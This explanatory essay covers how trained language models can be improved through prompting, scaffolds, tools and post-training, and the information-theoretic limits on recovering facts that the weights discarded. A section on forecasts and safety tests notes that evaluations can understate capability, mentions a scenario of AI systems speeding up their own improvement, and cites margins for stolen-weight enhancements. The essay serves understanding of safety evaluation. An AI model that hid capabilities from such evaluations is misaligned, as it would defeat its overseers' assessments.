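# Improving an already-trained AI model without retraining it, and the limits of post-training gains

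## What can be changed in a model after it has been trained

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. People can improve a finished model by writing better instructions for it, giving it more time on each problem, connecting it to tools, or adjusting its weights with a comparatively small amount of extra training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from such methods, and less from larger models alone. Researchers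 disagree about how much a model can improve without retraining, which here means training a new model from scratch.

### How a model is made and used

The first stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It does this by reducing the average of a penalty, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The penalty is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually open example, a base model with 32 billion weights whose main pre-training stage covered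 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Post-training is all the training that follows, starting from the existing weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score highly. The score may come from another network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic checker that compares a maths answer with the known result or runs a program against tests. The variant that uses a checker is called RL with checked answers, or RLVR in the research literature.

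Post-training can make a model much more useful with little computation. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an early OpenAI demonstration in which people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training the largest InstructGPT models took about 65 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives similar proportions for a recent model, with about 4,000 GPU-hours of post-training and 235,000 of pre-training. Post-training took nine of the 56 days spent training Olmo 3, partly because its developers had to run each stage several times to find good settings.

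Inference is the use of a trained model, during which its weights stay fixed. The model reads the prompt and computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

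### Three kinds of improvement

Improvements differ in what they touch, and so in whether the owner of a finished model can have them.

The lightest changes leave all the model's weights as they are, and the model is then called frozen. These inference-time methods change the prompt, the way the software samples answers, or the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Türkoğlu cites PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, which was tested on a set of maths word problems called GSM8K. When the prompt contained example questions with only their answers, PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps, PaLM wrote out its own steps and solved 56.9%. The gain was small or negative on problems that needed only one arithmetic step.

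A scaffold can also bring in an outside signal, meaning information that does not come from the model's weights. One system that Türkoğlu describes looked up passages in a copy of Wikipedia before answering. With a copy from 2016, it correctly identified 70% of the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. Replacing the copy changed its answers without retraining. Reflexion, a scaffold that gives the model the outcome of a failed attempt before the next one, also depends on an outside signal.

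Other methods change the weights, but at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. After the release of Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo 3 post-trained to reason step by step, Ettinger and colleagues continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate they assume for the original run, this would cost about $226,000, compared with $2.75 million for everything before it. The model's score rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 31.9% to 30.9%. The extra training did not target recall, so this result is weak evidence about how other post-training could affect it.

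The original training run cannot be changed afterwards. That includes its data, its objective (the quantity that training tries to reduce or raise), its architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) and its optimiser (the rule that turns each error into a change of the weights). Most developers have used the optimiser Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the size of the step across the matrix's directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports that Muon needs about half as much computation as Adam in pre-training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW, a standard form of Adam, on models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Switching to Muon after a model has been trained with Adam cannot recover the extra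 computation already used.

### Which gains carry over, and where they stop

The two questions for the evidence are which algorithmic improvements can be applied to an existing model and where the gains from its existing weights stop.

Whether a training method carries over to an already-trained model needs testing case by case, as the optimiser Muon shows. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pre-trained with Adam, on 100,000 maths examples. It then solved 61.7% of the GSM8K test when fine-tuned with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Muon alone does not explain the gap, because when the same researchers trained two small models from scratch, one with each optimiser, each did best when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pre-train it. They suggest that the two optimisers produce weights with different structures, and that updates from a different optimiser disturb what the model has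 already learned.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, partly solved the problem. This form of fine-tuning uses fewer resources because it freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction, W = W₀ + BA (up to a scaling factor), where B and A are thin matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and B and A share a dimension of 8, called the rank, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With LoRA, the two optimisers both scored 59.6% on maths, which was still below full fine-tuning with Adam. Limiting the size of the change removed the damage but did not restore the twofold saving from pre-training.

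Data that helps in pre-training can also lose part of its value when it is added later. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) trained four models of 8 billion weights from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained on general text only; for the other three, a fifth of the mixture was worked reasoning in maths, code and science. All four were then fine-tuned on reasoning data. The three models that had reasoning data in pre-training kept their advantage, which reached 19% on expert-level tests by the end of post-training, and more intensive fine-tuning of the plain model did not close the gap. The experiment covers only one model size, and a different post-training recipe might close more of the gap.

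The limits of post-training gains depend on which of three situations applies. The model may never have retained a piece of information, such as a date that appeared once in its training text, so only an outside signal can supply it. It may have the information or skill but rarely use it, and give the right answer in, say, one attempt out of twenty. Or it may have no stored answer but be able to compute one from what it has, such as the product of two numbers that never appeared together in training.

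Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that most of the benefit of post-training comes from drawing out and amplifying behaviour the base model already contains. The essay compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine and then gains a great deal from aerodynamics. It cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pre-training stayed the same. Those who think post-training teaches new skills point to a maths dataset on which performance kept improving up to 14 million examples. The essay responds that most of such gains come early, but it accepts that post-training can teach something new and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing what the base model could already do, which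 is hard to measure from a single attempt per problem.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem has probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

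In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. For each problem, draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose that one sample in four is correct. Six pairs are possible and three of them miss the correct sample, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of one in four into the earlier formula, which gives 44%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, and random error in the estimate of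 p therefore inflates the expected rate of failure.

The gap between the two measures can be large. Codex, the model in that work, was a GPT model further trained on public code. On a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, it solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Even when pass@k is high, a user receives the right answer only if something picks it out from the samples. A further fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers submitted only the sample with the highest average token probability, the figure was 44.5%.

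Pass@k can help distinguish a skill that a model rarely uses from one that it lacks. For example, two models could both have a pass@1 of 5%, one because it has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and the other because it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest. With 64 attempts per problem, the first solves 96% of the problems at least once, while the second still solves only 5%. This comparison is less useful when there are few possible answers, because a model can succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing is right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

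### Forecasts and safety tests

Retraining matters to forecasts of AI progress because it delays the benefits of new advances. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines this delay in a scenario where AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. In its simple model, the process takes about five months if every advance takes effect at once, and about 16 months if each requires retraining and the initial run lasts 100 days. The faster case fits better prompting, better tool use, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. Forethought calls the work a rough note, and the model ends with capabilities going to infinity, so the ratio between the two durations is more informative than the number of months. The delay is smaller if training runs shorten gradually as progress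 speeds up. In a companion analysis that assumes this, the acceleration is only about 20% slower.

A safety assessment can understate what a model will later be able to do, partly because the result depends on how much computation the tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, for a model to still succeed 80% of the time. For one recent model, with its weights unchanged, the figure was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of computation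 instead of as one score.

Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder to test for. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed that assessments include a safety margin for later post-training enhancements, whether made by the developer before the next round of tests or by outsiders who have stolen the weights. Epoch AI's 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called for a similar "safety buffer". The margin is difficult to set for open models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer probably cannot replicate in advance everything the research community will do with published weights, and proposes forecasting improvements and repeating evaluations as scaffolds and post-training advance.

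## Information theory and the argument that discarded information cannot be recovered

Training compresses text into a much smaller set of weights. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* estimates that trillions of words, or tens of terabytes, go into a model on the order of gigabytes. The weights cannot hold all of that text word for word, so training has to discard some of it. The main theoretical argument for a limit on post-training is that no later processing of the weights can restore what training discarded. The argument is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it first appears to, because a model can work out answers it never stored.

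### The argument step by step

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a random quantity X is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), which is roughly the number of well-chosen yes/no questions it takes, on average, to find out the value of X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a random decimal digit about 3.3 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

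where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(X) if Y settles the value of X completely.

Let D be the training data, W the weights, and Y any text that the model writes. Training produces W from D, and the model produces Y from W, which gives the chain D → W → Y. The chain requires that Y depend on D only through W. Under that condition the data-processing inequality holds:

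I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;W).

The information that W and Y jointly carry about D equals both I(D;W) + I(D;Y|W) and I(D;Y) + I(D;W|Y). The term I(D;Y|W) is zero because Y adds nothing about D once W is known. The term I(D;W|Y) cannot be negative. Therefore, I(D;Y) is at most I(D;W).

A better prompt does not change this result unless its author puts some knowledge of D into it. Fine-tuning a model on its own output does not change it either, because the new weights W′ come from W alone, so I(D;W′) ≤ I(D;W). *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) adds that a random process creates information in one sense, because it can turn one message into many different ones. But this new information is unrelated to anything earlier in the chain. For example, a model writes more varied text at a high temperature, but the added variety carries no information about its training data.

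Mutual information is defined for random quantities, but a finished model has one fixed set of weights. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) therefore treats the weights as one of many possible results of training, which vary with the data and the random starting point. I(D;W) is then zero if the weights are pure noise and highest if they memorise the whole dataset. The inequality holds for any value of I(D;W), so it establishes a limit but not its size. Researchers have separately estimated how many bits a model stores per weight.

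### Rate and distortion

Compression is lossless if the original can be rebuilt exactly, as with a zip file. Lossy compression permanently discards some of the data to make the file smaller. Conklin's example is a photograph that takes up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels and 3 megabytes as a JPEG, which drops fine variations in colour that the human eye is not very sensitive to.

Rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off. The rate is the amount of information that the compressed version keeps about the original, and the distortion is the average error in the reconstruction, under whatever measure of error suits the purpose. Each level of distortion has a lowest possible rate. For example, recording fair coin tosses without error takes one bit per toss, but half a bit per toss is enough if 11% of the recorded results may be wrong.

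A base model's error is measured by the penalty for poor predictions of the next token. A detail that helps predict a lot of text is worth the space it takes up. A date that appears once in trillions of words has almost no effect on the average penalty, so a model with limited capacity loses little by dropping it.

A model's confident answer is weak evidence that it has kept a fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study facts that follow no pattern, which a model can only memorise. They treat memorising as scoring each plausible claim on whether it is true. They prove that when few plausible claims are true, the best use of limited memory gives high confidence to some false ones, even with perfect data and optimal training. Their experiments on synthetic and real data agreed with this result.

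### A forgotten number and an unseen product

Suppose a random ten-digit number appeared in the training text and the weights kept only its first six digits. The full number carries log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33.2 bits. The weights hold 19.9 of these, and the four missing digits account for the other 13.3. Given the weights, all 10,000 possible endings are equally likely, so no prompt, chain of reasoning or vote among samples can raise the chance of a correct guess above 1 in 10,000.

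Trying 64 different endings raises the chance of including the right one only to 0.64%, and nothing in the weights distinguishes that ending from the others.

Multiplication works differently. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so almost none of their products appear in any training text. But if the weights retain the rules of arithmetic, those rules and the two numbers in the prompt determine the product exactly. The model only has to carry out the steps correctly, and extra computation can help with that.

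A model can restore an answer it no longer stores if the information it kept determines that answer. For example, the last character of a ten-digit ISBN, the older form of book identifier, is a checksum calculated from the first nine digits. A model that lost the last character but kept the other nine and the rule could restore it. Similarly, a model might work out a person's forgotten birth year from their age at a dated event. The inequality applies to information that is neither stored in the weights nor deducible from what is stored there.

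Phone numbers, exact quotations and obscure dates tend to resemble the random number, while much of mathematics and programming resembles the product. Many practical questions combine the two. A legal question, for example, may require both the wording of a statute and reasoning about how it applies.

### What documents, tools and checks add

The chain D → W → Y breaks when the model receives an outside signal. If it reads a document E before answering, its output depends on both W and E, and the limit becomes

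I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;W) + I(D;E|W).

The last term is the information the document provides beyond what the weights contain. A page that contains the forgotten number adds the missing 13.3 bits, whether a user pastes it in or a search tool finds it.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to models that learn about numerical records from prose descriptions. If a description leaves out a figure, the omission limits accuracy regardless of the model's size, post-training or inference compute. The paper accepts that putting the record itself in the prompt removes this limit, but argues that a model trained on prose will still be poorly suited to interpreting the record.

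An incomplete question also limits the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers a task whose correct answer depends partly on context that the prompt omits, as when someone asks for the right dose of a drug without giving the patient's weight. The model's answer cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the prompt does. This limit applies to every model, so a larger one would not help, but adding the missing context to the prompt would.

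Checks add information more slowly. A yes/no check adds at most one bit, and it adds a full bit only when both results are equally likely. Fourteen checks are enough to find the four missing digits if each one halves the remaining possibilities, for example by asking whether the ending is above 4,999. Asking "is it 7,316?" yields only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no. Finding the ending this way takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If the checker tests one digit at a time, it takes about 22. Feedback from software tests also varies, since a list of failed tests usually carries more information than a single pass/fail verdict.

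Reinforcement learning also receives its rewards through a narrow channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers long tasks on which a model writes more than a million tokens and then receives only a pass or a fail, which is less than one bit per million tokens. The paper estimates that reinforcement learning at the frontier now offers about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training. Beren (2026) makes a similar comparison in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. In pre-training, each token can supply up to log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

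Beren was puzzled that reinforcement learning nevertheless kept succeeding. Part of the explanation may be that some bits of information affect a model's behaviour more than others. Ten bits are too few to specify the four missing digits, but they are enough to select one of 1,024 strategies that a model can already carry out, and that choice could change its behaviour on every later problem. On this reasoning, rewards are much better suited to selecting skills than to teaching arbitrary facts.

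Text written by another model can also be an outside signal. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* concludes that the benefit of such text depends critically on how much information the post-trained model gains from the generating model. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can therefore add facts and skills that the original weights lacked.

### Compression measured inside language models

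Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, tested whether the training of large language models behaves like lossy compression. They used the information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory in which the purpose of the compressed version is to predict something else. As a language model reads a text X, its layers turn X into internal representations Z, which are long lists of numbers. The model uses Z to predict the text that follows, here called F. The best compression minimises

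I(X;Z) − β I(Z;F),

where β sets how much predictive information is worth relative to storage. A good representation keeps what helps to predict F and drops the rest of X.

The researchers plotted each model on an information plane, a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;F) on the vertical axis. Because Z comes from X, the data-processing inequality prevents I(Z;F) from exceeding I(X;Z). They treated the line where the two are equal as the limit of optimal compression and used the ratio I(Z;F)/I(X;Z) to measure how close a model comes to it. They note that this line is generally looser than the true information-bottleneck limit.

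Estimating these quantities for a large model is difficult because the representations have thousands of dimensions. The method scales every representation to the same length, scatters random reference points over the resulting sphere, and assigns each representation mostly to the points nearest to it. The average share at each point gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to calculate. The researchers then repeated the calculation for positions in the text that share the same token or sequence of up to four tokens, since longer sequences rarely repeat. The fall in entropy estimates the mutual information. The texts were 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

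OLMo2's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so the researchers could follow the whole process. In the version with 7 billion weights, I(Z;F) rose first. At about the time the prediction penalty stopped falling quickly, I(X;Z) began to fall and the model moved towards the limit. The 32-billion-weight version followed a similar path. The 1-billion-weight version completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the limit, which suggests that a model must be a certain size to compress such varied text well. Information-bottleneck theory had predicted the two phases, but researchers disputed how general they were, partly because in some small networks the second phase depended on the mathematical function used between layers.

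The study also compared 47 open-weight models on six benchmarks. The average score correlated most strongly with preference information (r = 0.76), which is how much the representations reflect which of two answers human raters preferred. Its correlation with closeness to optimal compression was 0.52. The models differ in size, training data and post-training, so neither correlation shows that better compression causes better performance.

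In two families of models, post-training increased preference information and hardly changed I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues suggest that pre-training does the broad compression and post-training edits the compressed information. In the companion essay, Conklin describes post-training as changing the purpose of the compression, so that information about which answers people like becomes more important and information useful only for continuing raw text is removed. If this is right, post-training can discard information as well as elicit it.

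The study measures what a model's internal representations keep about the text it is reading, not which training facts its weights have lost. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) distinguish the weights, which represent past training data, from the activations (their term for the internal representations), which represent new inputs. A model that reads "the number ends in" could represent all four words perfectly and still not have the digits stored in its weights. So the results support the description of training as compression, but they don't measure I(D;W), the quantity that limits recovery.

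Achille and colleagues propose measuring the information in a model's weights by how precisely each weight has to be stored. A weight holds no information about the task if changing it has no effect on the model's errors, and a lot if a tiny change causes many errors. In their framework, a limit on the information in the weights also limits the information in the activations, but the reverse does not hold. Measurements of activations like those of Conklin and colleagues therefore cannot replace measurements of the weights.

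### Whether computation can create information

Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt the message, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. But the encrypted version is almost useless to a reader with ordinary computing resources.

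Their alternative measure depends on the reader. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods that the reader can use, and let H𝒱(Y|X) be the lowest average penalty that any of these methods achieves when it predicts Y from X. The usable information is

I𝒱(X→Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y|X),

where H𝒱(Y) is the lowest penalty without access to X. Decryption raises this quantity from about zero to a high value. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a violation of the data-processing inequality. It is a violation only in the sense that the inequality does not hold for their new measure, and it remains true for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, as making existing information easier to use.

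Nottingham, a self-described non-specialist, objects in a blog post that such examples don't count the information contained in the processing method. A person who tries every key also has to recognise which output is a real message, which requires knowledge of the language. This is a fair point about where information comes from, but it has less force for a finished language model, because pre-training has already put many such methods into the weights, including knowledge of languages and of common procedures. The model's owner can use them on new problems.

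Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop the idea further by separating what a learner with limited computation can learn from what looks random to it. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable. A string of random digits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a simple repeating pattern has little of either. A rough estimate of epiplexity comes from a model's training curve, as the area between its penalty during training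 and its final penalty.

One of their experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. With rule 15, the models learned quickly and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the final rows were random. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, but rule 54 produced far more learnable structure than the other two.

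AlphaZero, their best-known example, learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm fit into a short program, while the trained weights take up megabytes. An observer with unlimited computation could derive the weights from that program, so in Shannon's sense they contain almost no new information. But for anyone with limited computation, they contain a great deal that would take a lot of computation to work out again.

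Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues closely resembles the example of the missing digits. They applied rule 30 four times to a random row of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, the model's total penalty for predicting the final row settled at h bits, exactly the amount of information missing. More training could not lower the penalty or recover the missing information, but the model did learn a new inference procedure. It used the early cells of the final row to narrow down the hidden ones and so predict the later cells better. The computation this required grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with trying every possibility and eliminating those that do not fit.

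Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position followed by the moves. Both formats contain the same games and so the same Shannon information, but the one that began with the position was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both models did about equally well at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but the model trained on the harder format was considerably better at judging which side had the advantage. The way training data is presented can therefore affect how much reusable structure a base model's weights contain. The researchers caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task.

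*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) accounts for the effects of computation without introducing a new kind of information. It treats the data-processing inequality as an upper limit that applies equally to every method, so the inequality cannot be used to identify which method will find something useful. The paper defines accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from the available evidence. A larger budget can raise this amount, but never above the limit.

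They illustrate the idea with a list of n positions, of which one contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. The whole list identifies the position of the 1 with certainty, but a learner that can inspect only b positions may not find it. On average the learner gains

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits. For a list of 1,024 positions, the ceiling is 10 bits, and inspecting half of them yields 5.5. Inspecting more positions gives the learner more information even though the list never changes.

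Finzi and colleagues call such a gain the creation of information, while Zenil and colleagues call it access to information that was already there. The difference is largely one of definition, since both accept the inequality for mutual information and hold that a learner with limited resources can use only part of what its data contain. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) finds that several theories of limited learners share this distinction between the information present and the information a learner can use. On either account, more computation can produce a product that the model has never seen, but no amount can recover four random digits. Neither group measures how much usable information remains in a given language model's weights.

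### Models that train on their own output

Zenil and colleagues also examine what happens when a model generates the targets for its own further training. Suppose that a model with output distribution Q produces text and that its successor R learns to predict this text. The average penalty is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R),

where KL(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so pure imitation has no direction of improvement.

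In practice, copying a model from a limited number of samples loses more information. In a simplified version of this process, each successor's probabilities are the frequencies observed in N samples from its predecessor, so rare outputs can be missed by chance and never return. The diversity of the outputs, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N of its current value in each round. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original diversity remains on average after 100 rounds.

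A little outside data can prevent this, even if its share shrinks over time. Zenil and colleagues consider a model whose distribution moves a fraction of the way towards a fixed external one in each round. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model gets arbitrarily close to the external distribution. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original difference always remains. The total correction across all rounds matters more than the share of outside data in any one round.

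This also explains why AlphaZero is not a counterexample. It generated all of its own games, but rules it could not change determined who won. A proof checker provides the same kind of outside check in mathematics, and a benchmark run on real hardware provides one for a program's speed. Zenil and colleagues argue that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means constructing and testing explicit programs, equations or hypotheses. Their definition includes neural networks that do this, so their conclusion excludes fewer systems than the paper's title suggests.

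*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality to repeated self-training. If Wₜ are the weights in round t and S is the skill to be acquired, then the mutual information between them cannot increase from one round to the next, or I(Wₜ₊₁;S) ≤ I(Wₜ;S), as long as neither data generation nor training uses outside information about S. External data or checks against correct answers remove this limit.

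They also trained a model with 4 billion weights for 15 rounds using R-Zero, a method in which one copy of the model writes questions and another answers them. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. The run is not a clean test of the theorem because it compared the generated answers with the correct ones, which are an outside signal.

A model's accuracy can rise without any new information. In its usual form, R-Zero treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, a vote among many samples will almost always pick the right answer, and training on the result will raise pass@1. If a wrong answer is the most common one, the same procedure makes the error more frequent. Unlike pure imitation, this selection favours some of the model's answers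 over others, but it improves accuracy only where the most common answer is already right.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, study a related puzzle in fine-tuning on human preferences. Developers can train a model directly on the preference data, or they can first train a separate reward model on the data and then use reinforcement learning. The second route can only lose information, because the reward model learns only from that data and the model's own samples add none, yet it gives the strongest results. Of the explanations they tested, the best supported was that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can learn this simpler task well from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the behaviours that score highly.

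## Probes of what models store and what they fail to recall

The data-processing inequality limits recovery only of facts missing from a model's weights, but a wrong answer does not show whether the model lacks the fact or stores it but fails to recall it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by measuring how much a model can store, reading its internal states, and asking for the same fact in several ways.

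### How many bits a weight can hold

Nobody can measure exactly how much information ordinary text contains, because much of it is predictable from the rest. Capacity experiments therefore use artificial data with random content of known size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. A university chosen from a list of 300 carries log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, however the sentence is worded, and it can't be predicted from the rest of the text. They trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits the weights must contain to explain the models' accuracy.

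Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. When the training data also contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts at 100 appearances fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of each useful passage cut the loss to a factor of two. Developers often shrink finished models by storing each weight in fewer bits. In their tests, Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8 bits per weight preserved all the facts, while 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

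Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the dataset using the model, which is the sum of −log₂ p(x) over all sequences x, and subtracted this from the original total. The difference is how much information the model stores about the data. It rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore store about 5,100 of these sequences.

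Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not store the data as efficiently as possible. The largest model in the random-data experiments also had only 20 million weights. The result depends on the task as well. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and measured about 0.8 bits per weight.

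At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, or 17,000 times the model's capacity. (They give a smaller figure of about 7 terabytes, which is still nearly 2,000 times the capacity.)

The raw size of the text overstates its information, because text is repetitive and predictable. If a good model needs about 3 bits to encode each token, the 60 terabytes shrink to 5.6 terabytes. Much of that encodes the choice of wording rather than facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain about 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion weights could store at 2 bits per weight. Obscure facts need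 far more room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and improved on text it had not seen. With enough data, it completed training passages no more often than new ones. A correct completion is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored a passage, since the model may have produced it from general patterns.

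### Facts that appear once in the training text

A model with unlimited capacity would still lack some facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

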